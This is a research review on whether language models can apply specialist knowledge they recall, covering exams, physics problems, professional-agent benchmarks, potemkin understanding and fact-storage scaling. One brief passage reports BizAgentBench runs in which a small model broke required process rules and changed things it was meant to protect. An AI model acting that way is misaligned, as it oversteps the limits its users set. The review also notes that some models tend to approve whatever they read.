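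Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. Qwen2.5's score rose from 5% at 3 billion parameters to 18% at 32 billion, but it gained only one more point at 72 billion, which is well within the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1 was the largest model and had the highest score, but it is also a thinking model. Thinking alone did not produce its lead, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's answers scored only 20%.

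SteuerLLM beat a general-purpose model more than twice its size, so training on the right material can make up for having fewer parameters. However, Wind and colleagues generated its training data from real exam material. Some of its advantage may therefore come from familiarity with tax exams, which would be less useful to a tax adviser.

SteuerEx does not test recall separately, so the low scores do not show how much legal knowledge the models had but failed to use.

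### Fields where application was not always harder

Bloom's levels do not predict which questions are hard for a model. In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) took recommended practices from a book on teaching, the US dietary guidelines and a guide to recovering from a stroke. One of the teaching practices is to begin each class by revisiting students' earlier predictions. A language model then wrote short scenarios in which somebody breaks one of the practices, but the scenarios don't name it.

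Each scenario came with four multiple-choice questions:

- **Remember:** which practice did the person break?
- **Understand:** which practice best explains the problem?
- **Apply:** which practice should the person use next time?
- **Analyse:** which practice fits the scenario best compared with the others?

The options referred to the same practices each time, in different words. Eight models answered 2,400 questions in each field, with these average scores:

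| Field | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 62% | 56% | 49% | 74% |
| Diet advice | 67% | 56% | 62% | 58% |
| Caregiving after a stroke | 67% | 73% | 72% | 81% |

Applying was much harder than analysing in teaching, but slightly easier in diet advice, where the difference was statistically significant. In caregiving, the models did better on Apply questions than on Remember questions, a fuller reversal of the usual order.

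The wording of the options may explain much of this. Every option in the Analyse questions includes an advantage and a disadvantage of the practice, which gives the model more clues to match with the scenario. The Remember questions also require more than recall, because the model must work out from somebody's behaviour which practice is missing. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that models can use practices they cannot recall. They do show that a label such as "apply" is a poor predictor of how hard a question will be for a model.

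On the same questions, greater model size helped about equally with Remember and Apply questions, as it did with recall and reasoning in the study of HIV care. In teaching, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 outscored the 7-billion one by 8.4 points on Remember questions and 11.4 on Apply questions. The gains were 1.9 and 2.0 points in diet advice, and 10.8 and 9.7 in caregiving. However, the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 7-billion one on both kinds of teaching question.

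*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing recall and application on the same material, though that was not its aim. AI agents wrote multiple-choice questions on machine learning and finance from five textbooks. In early trials, most of the easy and medium questions, such as those about definitions, were too simple to distinguish between models, so the benchmark kept only hard questions that tested applying, analysing, evaluating or creating. The best of 12 models answered 72% of these correctly in machine learning, 68% in corporate finance and 50% in personal finance.

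Faulty questions explain few of these failures. Human experts examined 88 questions that at least one of the two strongest models got wrong and found only two incorrect answer keys. But Bloom level and difficulty change together in the comparison with the early trials, because Islam and colleagues allowed questions at the lower Bloom levels only if they were easy. To write a hard question, an agent planned a chain of steps, each using a concept from the chapter, and then wrote a question whose solution follows that chain. The models may have failed because they could not apply the concepts, or because they made one mistake in a long solution.

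### Physics calculations

Frontier models can now apply highly specialised knowledge to new problems with great accuracy. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for research calculations whose answers nobody had published and a model could not guess. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The researchers gave the 50 problems to five AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools, for example to run code. Each agent attempted the problems once with web search and once without.

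| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Many of the problems are variations on published work. One extends a calculation about black holes from a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one. The solver has to understand the original paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. One of the paper's authors needed about a day for this. With web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from the paper but did not adapt them to four dimensions.

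Web search had little effect, which suggests that missing knowledge was not the main difficulty for the weaker models. When they could search the literature, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only three more problems and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash two more. GLM 5.3 solved fewer with search, largely because an early sign error spread through a set of linked problems. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, since many problems depend on formulas that the questions do not supply. However, differences of a few problems may be due to chance, because each agent made only one attempt under each condition.

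With web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it, and the intended solution depends partly on reading the question loosely. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

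Astra's score rules out the broad claim that language models can recall specialist concepts but not use them. However, each problem specifies what to calculate, which makes it easier than much professional work. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist must first find a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation. In their experience, current agents are poor at judging which questions are interesting and at switching to a simpler problem when the first proves too hard, though they did not measure either ability.

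### Professional projects

Projects from other professions remain much harder for the same models. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of work. More than 250 professionals helped create the tasks, mostly from projects they had already completed. In one task, the agent must lay out a circuit board from a diagram, and in another it must write a structured summary of a company's annual financial report. The agents work on a virtual computer with the necessary files and software and have up to five hours for each task.

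The researchers tested the agents on a public subset of about 150 tasks. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's Codex software, fully completed 24.0% of them. On the easiest group of tasks, it completed 38.1% and averaged 64.7% with partial credit. On the hardest group, it completed none and averaged 11.2% with partial credit, and no agent completed more than 2.6%.

Scores have since risen. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, reports in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* that by November 2026 the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had completed 45.9% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. The new version has 122 public tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the original study, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

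GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex for both the physics problems and the professional projects, so the difference between its two scores must come mainly from the tasks.

| | TheoPhysEval | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | A question that states what to calculate | A project description, input files and professional software |
| Time an expert needs | About a day or less | Hours to weeks |
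| What the agent must produce | One or a few values | Finished work, such as a design, a spreadsheet or a report |
| How the researchers check it | Comparison with a known answer | Mostly scripts that compare the work with an expert's version |
| GPT-6 Astra's success rate | 98% | 42.6% |

The professional projects can take an expert much longer, which may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of task. Automatic checking does not explain it, because computers can check the results of both. The strict rule for passing also matters, as it did in Fang and colleagues' simulated consultations. GPT-6 Astra earned 73.1% of the available credit on the newer version, far above its success rate.

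Snorkel AI reports that Astra completed 68.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests another kind of scientific work using researchers' own procedures. This result lies between the other two and suggests that Astra's near-perfect physics score depends partly on the form of the problems, not only on the subject.

Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code by cause. About three quarters of the failed tasks involved misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of specialist knowledge. The agent often wrote its own short programs instead of using the profession's usual software.

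Other explanations are possible. An agent that chooses the wrong approach may know the relevant facts but lack a procedure for using them. It may also avoid professional software because it is bad at operating programs through windows and menus. About a third of the public tasks rely mainly on such a program.

But the models may well have lacked some of the facts. In his own experiment, Sheppert asked five frontier models increasingly specialised questions about medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing, with each question following up on the model's previous answer. On his scale, levels 4 to 6 cover textbook knowledge and professional knowledge begins at level 7. The models answered correctly up to an average level of between 3.45 and 7.55, depending on the model and the subject. Another language model marked the answers, so the levels are more useful for comparing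 models than as exact limits. Still, they show that a model can answer ordinary questions about a field but lack the more detailed facts that a professional would use.

The software around a model can also greatly affect how many tasks it completes, even with the same number of parameters. In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of the tasks in Codex and 20.5% in another program, OpenClaw. Among the better-designed programs, however, the choice of model affected scores about three times as much as the choice of program.

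Models also struggle with realistic work in law and engineering, but the evidence is less detailed. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tested models on 480 tasks created by corporate lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants, with 160 from each profession. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of the tasks on its first attempt. In later tests listed by Snorkel AI, the best models completed 46.0% of a set of legal tasks and 27.8% of a set of manufacturing tasks, which require decisions based on scattered information from factories, engineers and suppliers. There are no matching tests of legal or engineering knowledge, so these scores do not measure any gap between what models know and what they can do.

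The business tasks in *BizAgentBench* (2026) suggest that small and large models fail differently. To succeed, an agent must reach the goal, follow the required process and avoid changing anything it was supposed to protect. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 32 of 50 runs, and in 16 of its 18 failures it followed the process and protection rules but did not reach the goal. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, broke those rules in 125 of 150 runs and never succeeded. The two models come from different developers and differ in more than size, so the comparison does not show how many of these failures a larger Qwen model would avoid.

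## Whether passing an exam shows that a model understands a concept

The comparisons so far mostly treat a good exam score as evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge. If models can pass exams without that knowledge, part of the gap between their exam scores and their practical work comes from measurement error, and a model that fails in practice may know less than its score suggests. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* raised this concern early. We can usually assume that a person who scores well has the knowledge the test is meant to measure, but it is unclear what the same score shows about a model.

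### Why an exam might work for people but not for models

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal argument for doubting that passing an exam shows a model understands a concept. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define a haiku incorrectly and write one incorrectly, so a single question can reveal the mistake.

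The argument starts with the set X of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to every text it treats as valid and 0 to every other text. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a smallest possible set of questions for which the following is true of every f in F_h:

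if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. A model might interpret the concept in a way that no person would, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong about other cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake settlements known as Potemkin villages.

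"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that an exam made of keystone questions is valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the exam would also work if models made some of the mistakes that people make and no others.

Models sometimes generalise differently from people. *CogGym* (2026) includes a game in which players see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 participants thought that 41 was likely to belong. Recent models accepted it every time because it is odd, while people also considered how close the numbers were to each other. Neither answer is wrong. The researchers picked this example because the disagreement was so large, so it does not show how common such differences are.

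*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) offers a reason to expect that a model will sometimes explain a concept well but fail to apply it. In people, these two abilities usually go together, so one is good evidence of the other. In a language model, many internal mechanisms, some more reliable than others, contribute to each answer, and the mix that produces a good explanation may differ from the one that handles a practical case. A wrong answer is also inconclusive, because the model may contain a sound procedure that other mechanisms outweigh.

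Looking inside a model can sometimes show whether it understands a concept. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose which other symptom to ask about in a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. It chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When the experimenters suppressed the model's internal representation of pre-eclampsia, it chose decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis. At least in this case, the first answer depended on the model's representation of the right disease and not just on words that often occur together.

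### What the potemkin test found

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone question. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept in three ways:

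- **Classifying:** deciding whether an example is an instance of the concept.
- **Generating:** writing a new example that meets certain constraints.
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB poem rhymes its first line with its third and its second with its fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, it supplied "soft" to rhyme with "out". It then seemed to recognise that the two words do not rhyme.

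The researchers report potemkin rates of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first rate is on a different scale from the other two, because the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers only for classifying. They did this so that a rate of 1 would equal random guessing, which gets half of the classification questions right.

| Task | Reported rate | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
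|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 60% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 60% |

Doubling the error rate is a reasonable correction for guessing, equivalent to subtracting normalised accuracy from 1. For example, an accuracy of 72.5% gives a normalised accuracy of (0.725 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, and 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Critics have complained that doubling inflates the failure rate, and it does if a reader takes 0.55 to mean that the models got 55% of the questions wrong. The paper encourages this reading by defining the rate as a proportion of incorrect answers. The choice of scale also affects the conclusion, since classifying is the hardest of the three tasks by the reported rates but the easiest by the share of correct answers.

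### Other explanations for the failures

A definition may not be a keystone even for people. Ryle's chess pupil could repeat every rule and still play badly, and *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that a person can get perfect exam scores without understanding the subject. If people can also recite a definition they cannot use, the definition fails the paper's own requirement for a keystone, and a model that does the same has a weakness that people share.

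Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they counted a model as passing the keystone only if it had also classified several examples correctly. They then checked whether it got all ten of another set of classification questions right, and found that the longer keystones helped only modestly. But this is a demanding standard. A model with a 72.5% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would meet it only 4% of the time, and one with a 95% chance would meet it 60% of the time.

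The researchers also did not give the test to people. They argue from selected examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That may be true of those examples, but it doesn't show how people would score on the whole test. Zhou and colleagues found that doctors were also less accurate on harder tasks than on exam questions.

Some of the classification errors probably come from unreliable answer keys. For the psychological biases, the models read posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and judged whether the writer showed a particular bias. Three psychologists judged each post, and the majority answer counted as correct even if one of them disagreed. The models were right on about 65% of these posts, compared with about 79% of the examples in game theory, where the concepts have mathematical definitions. DeepSeek-R1 classified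 91% of the game theory examples correctly but only 59% of the posts.

Game theory was the hardest field in the generating task, with an average failure rate of about 71%. A computer program marked the answers, so disputed opinions cannot explain the failures. But some prompts asked for a game with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes in which no player can gain without another losing) and no repeated numbers. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still fail to find numbers that fit. Each model also wrote only one game per concept, so the rates for individual models are very uncertain.

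Prompt wording can affect scores even more than marking does. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) found that a sample answer in an earlier prompt biased models toward that answer. After they removed the sample and restricted the output to valid answers, the score of Meditron3, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, rose from 16.8% to 55.8% on the same exams. Qwen3.5-122B's score changed by less than one percentage point.

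The earlier prompt also distorted a comparison between two Polish models of different sizes. PLLuM, with 70 billion parameters, scored only 39.4% with that prompt, while Bielik, with 11 billion, scored 55.0%. With the new prompt, PLLuM was slightly ahead, at 57.1% against 55.8%. The potemkin test may contain similar errors, though they could have raised some scores as well as lowered others.

### Whether models contradict themselves

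A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or it may have no stable idea of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues ran a separate incoherence test on nine models. Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept. The researchers then showed each model its own texts in a new conversation and asked whether each text was an instance of the concept.

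The average incoherence score was 0.22. The researchers doubled this figure too, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and o3-mini, a thinking model, less than 2%. DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3, with an incoherence score of 0.04 against 0.13, but it was not generally better at using concepts. It classified examples more accurately than V3 and generated them about equally well, but had a higher failure rate in editing (0.52 against 0.36).

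A model can contradict itself even when it understands a concept. If it miscounts the syllables while writing a haiku and later rejects the poem, its later judgement is correct and its only mistake was in the writing.

The researchers' other automatic test used MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write and answer five related questions. It then graded its own answers, along with versions of them to which it had deliberately added a subtle error. The researchers again doubled the failure rate, so the reported 0.62 means that about 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones.

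Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound because the test misses cases in which a model approves its own mistake. That argument supports a lower bound of 31%, not 62%, on the share of failures. Even the lower figure may include proofreading failures, since a model can understand a concept and still overlook a small error it planted earlier. This test and the incoherence test also give very different results for some models. o3-mini, which was very consistent on the incoherence test, had a failure rate of 0.66 on this one, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46.

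*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, June 2026) is a larger study of whether a model's responses are consistent with each other. It used 12 kinds of test on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and covered 491 concepts from general, medical, financial and workplace questions. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. Scores run from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

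When the models later judged examples of a concept that they had written themselves, their average score was 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for deliberately invalid ones. The average of the two is 0.78, as the 2025 incoherence score of 0.22 would imply, so there is no sign here that newer models are more consistent. But the comparison is weak because the concepts and prompts changed. GPT-4o, the least consistent model in 2025, came close to perfect agreement on several of the newer tests of examples and attributes.

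Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that a consistent model is not necessarily accurate. They measured how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it. The comparison between models covers only ten models and depends heavily on one test, which checks whether a model approves an answer with an incomplete explanation. The researchers acknowledge that a model that tends to approve whatever it reads may also look consistent.

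### Newer models on puzzles with exact answers

Two later studies avoid disputed labels by using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) or puzzles modelled on it. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

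*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public ARC puzzles. The models solved 63–89% of them in the usual way. The researchers then asked the models to use each puzzle's rule in five other ways: write a program that carries it out, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from a finished grid. The models passed all five for only 21–58% of the puzzles.

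Part of this drop comes from requiring success on all five, as with the strict pass rule in Fang and colleagues' simulated consultations. To see whether the variety of uses mattered, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it tried five different uses once each, and in 20.2% when it repeated a single use five times. So most of the failures would have occurred without any change of use. When the researchers left out the task of inventing pairs, the difference almost disappeared (15.0% against 14.4%).

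Beger and colleagues also looked at wrong answers from models that had written a correct program for the same puzzle. Only 21% of those answers agreed with the model's own program, so the models were mostly not applying some other rule consistently. But each task began in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule from the examples again and may have failed because it did not find it the second time. A model does not have to rediscover a specialist fact stored during pretraining, so the result is only indirect evidence about professional knowledge.

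In *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues released 1,600 new puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as counting or being inside something. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

An exam with one question per concept can therefore credit a model with a rule that it applies only some of the time. Qwen3.5-27B solved all ten grids in 23% of puzzles, compared with about 1% if it had an independent 63.5% chance on every grid, so it must apply some rules quite reliably and others hardly at all. Faulty puzzles probably explain few of its failures, because the researchers checked every puzzle by hand and at least one model solved all ten grids in 68.9% of them.

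Within each family, larger models did better. Qwen3.5 solved 32.9% of grids at 9 billion parameters and 63.5% at 27 billion, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS solved 28.1% at 20 billion and 45.4% at 120 billion. Training mattered at least as much as size, since the older Qwen3-32B solved only 10.5%. A model with 18 million parameters, trained only on these puzzles, solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles after seeing three examples of each, and in 58.3% after seeing 24. It had learned only those rules, but its success shows that applying a rule reliably does not in itself require a large model.

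Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5-27B represents the puzzles internally. Puzzles that require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar representations even when their rules otherwise differed. The representations therefore contain some general information about the rules, but the researchers have not shown that the model uses it to solve the puzzles.

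### Clues in the answer options

Multiple-choice options can help a model that does not know the answer. Lasik and colleagues cite an experiment in which models saw the options without the question and still beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 percentage points.

Researchers reworked about 26,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists to remove clues in the answer options. Some of the original questions list several statements and offer options such as "1 and 3", so a model that knows statement 2 is false can rule out every option that includes it. In the reworked version, the model must list all the true statements itself. Other reworked questions allow more than one answer, or replace the right answer with "none of the answers is correct".

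| Model | Original questions | Reworked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 41.3% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 67.1% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 54.4% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 60.0% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 64.4% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5 (35 billion) | 74.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (122 billion) | 77.3% | 47.0% |

These drops are too large for clues alone to explain. There are 31 ways to choose one or more of five statements, so a guessing model would list exactly the right ones only about 3% of the time, against 20% for an ordinary five-option question. A single misjudged statement also makes the whole answer wrong. Where possible, the researchers' software allowed the models to output only the answer, so they could not think first. Thinking had greatly improved DeepSeek's score when Zhou and colleagues removed the right answer from the options.

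A model's tendency to favor certain answers can also affect these scores. MediPhi, a small medical model, was the only one whose score rose on the reworked Polish questions, because it tended to choose "none of the answers is correct" regardless of its knowledge of the subject.

Removing the clues widened the gap between larger and smaller models in one family and narrowed it in another. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters outscored the 9-billion-parameter version by 13 points on the original questions and by 25 on the reworked ones. The larger Llama model outscored the smaller one by 26 points on the original questions but by only 4 on the reworked ones, though the larger model also comes from a later release. An exam may therefore understate or overstate the advantage of a larger model.

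Open-ended questions remove the answer options. Qwen3.5-122B answered 63.1% of these correctly, but they were not the same questions as the multiple-choice ones, so this score does not measure a drop. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the answers. In a sample of 743, it accepted 270, while medical experts accepted 220. The experts were more likely to reject answers with invented medical terms or mistakes in unnecessary details. Model-marked scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

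### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain the test questions. The model may then remember an answer it could not otherwise have given. Public exams are especially exposed. If the practical test is new, contamination raises only the exam score, which makes the gap between the two scores look larger than it is. Contamination can also affect practical tests. For example, some models may have remembered the fixes for well-known software bugs used as test problems.

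The effect of contamination is hard to measure. The models that Mondorf and colleagues tested on ARC puzzles solved 54.4% of the grids in an older collection, public since 2023, but only 31.2% in the researchers' new collection. Contamination may explain some of this difference, but the new puzzles could also be harder. For example, they show the results of counting in a less familiar way.

Beger and colleagues found an even larger drop. On 50 new puzzles, the five models they tested passed all five uses 1–8% of the time. Developers had reportedly used the public ARC puzzles to train at least one of these models, Claude Opus 4.6. But the researchers also judged the new puzzles harder than the public ones.

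On the Polish exams, contamination does not seem to explain the falling scores. Lasik and colleagues estimated what share of the questions from three years of exams was in the training data of each of six models. For Llama 3.3, the estimates were about 18% for 2015 and 14–18% for 2026. Meta released Llama 3.3 in 2024, so unless the 2026 exam reused old questions, most of the 2026 estimate must be error. The estimates also bore little relation to how far each model's score fell on the reworked questions. They cover only the questions, and the answers may not have been in the training data.

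### What a fair comparison must hold constant

An experimenter comparing recall with application needs two sets of questions that differ only in whether the model has to state a fact or use it. Such questions could be about the first section's patient with suspected pancreatitis, who has typical pain and a lipase level of 640.

| What to hold constant | How to do it |
|---|---|
| The fact | Make both questions depend on the rule that lipase must be more than three times the upper limit of normal |
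| Other skills | Ask separately whether 640 is more than three times 160 |
| Information | State the pain, the lipase level and the normal range in the patient question |
| Answers and marking | Require one short written answer to each question and use the same grader |
| Consistency | Ask each question ten times, with new wording and new numbers |
| Exposure in training | Write both sets of questions after the model's training has ended |
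| Working conditions | Use the same instructions, time for thinking and tools |

If a model reliably states the rule and does the arithmetic but misjudges the patient, it has failed to apply a fact it can recall. The experimenter can then change one condition at a time. For example, leaving out the lipase result tests whether the model will request it, much as the dental study compared interviews with full case descriptions. To measure the effect of size, the experimenter would give the same questions to models from one family with the same training. Doctors should answer them too, because if their scores also drop, the cause may be the difficulty of the task.

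## How stored facts and reasoning ability grow with model size

Larger models store more facts and usually solve more problems, but the two improvements have partly different causes. How many facts a model can store depends mainly on how many parameters it has. Its reasoning ability depends at least as much on its training and the computation it does for each answer as on parameter count. A model with about 2 billion parameters can now solve many competition mathematics problems while scoring little better than random guessing on hard science questions.

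### How many facts a model can store

Exam scores are a poor measure of how much knowledge a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that an early Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge and one with 7 billion scored 48.9%. The larger model's score was 1.3 times as high, but this doesn't mean it can store only 1.3 times as much.

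The researchers measured storage in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, because 16 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 65,536 possibilities. A birth city drawn from 200 carries about 7.6 bits. The five details together come to about 47 bits, not counting the person's name. Because the details are random, a model cannot work them out and has to store them.

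Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on sentences containing these details, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it had stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, regardless of their depth or width. Models trained on each fact 100 times stored about one bit per parameter.

At two bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold

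8 billion × 2 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes

of facts. The model itself takes up 16 gigabytes if each parameter occupies 16 bits, so the facts account for an eighth of the file. By Allen-Zhu and Li's rough estimate, even a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Real models will usually fall short of this. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, so a model's store of facts depends on how developers prepare the training text as well as on how much of it they use.

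These results suggest that small models have enough room for specialist facts. By the two-bit rule, a model with 1 billion parameters can store about 40 million of the invented biographies, and the Gemma 3 model that failed to encode most of Calderon and colleagues' facts is that size. The rules of a speciality such as gastroenterology would presumably fill a small part of that space. Small models more likely lack specialist facts because those facts were rare in the training text and had to share space with everything else. If so, a developer could give a small model a great deal of specialist knowledge by repeating the right text in training, though the model would then store fewer other facts.

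Developers often shrink a model to fit on a laptop by using fewer bits for each parameter. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, using eight bits for each parameter did not reduce storage capacity, but using four reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Many large models, including DeepSeek-V3, also use only some of their parameters for each word. One model of this type used 8.8% of its parameters at a time but stored nearly as much as an ordinary model of the same total size. For recall, the total number of parameters is therefore a better measure of size than the number used for each word.

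### Why rare facts need large models

In ordinary training text, some facts appear millions of times and others only a few times. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how recall depends on this frequency and on model size in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The best-covered topic was climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, and one of the most obscure was preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference was real, and another model judged whether it was relevant. Together, these checks produced a score from 0 to 1.

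For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, this formula fitted the scores best:

recall = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The function σ gives an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 0 and near 1 and steep in between. The formula predicts these scores:

| Parameters | Topic with 1,000,000 works | Topic with 10,000 works | Topic with 100 works |
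|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 70 billion | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Making a model ten times larger has the same effect in this formula as making the topic about 1,600 times more common. Even so, obscure topics need much larger models than popular ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, still 20 times the size of the largest model they tested. They recommend letting models look up facts this rare.

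The references show the same pattern. The real papers that Llama 3.1 named typically had about 2,400 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and about 800 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book with different dates.

The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores, so it describes a tendency and cannot predict whether a given model knows a given fact. The number of published works is only a substitute for how often a topic appears in training text, which most developers keep secret. References are also an unusual kind of fact, because the details of one paper may appear in few others, while a diagnostic rule may appear in many.

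The effect of size is clearer for simpler facts. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested the Pythia models, which all trained on 300 billion tokens. On questions about capitals, authors, company founders and similar facts, accuracy rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. The effect of how often a fact's subject is mentioned was less consistent. When the prompt contained a false capital, most Pythia models still gave the true one more often for frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3 with 14 billion or 32 billion parameters showed no such pattern. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, which may have included even the least-mentioned countries often enough for it to store their capitals firmly, but few specialist facts are as common as capitals.

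### How best to divide a training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more training text. The computation needed is roughly

6 × parameters × pieces of text

With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, for example, a developer can train a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 billion pieces of text, or one with 500 million parameters on 2 billion pieces.

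Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether the best way to split compute between model size and training text depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and tested them on 19 datasets, some of knowledge questions and some of programming tasks. For each budget, they plotted error against the number of parameters, and the lowest point on the curve marks the best split. The curves are roughly U-shaped because a very small model cannot hold enough and a very large one is trained on too little text.

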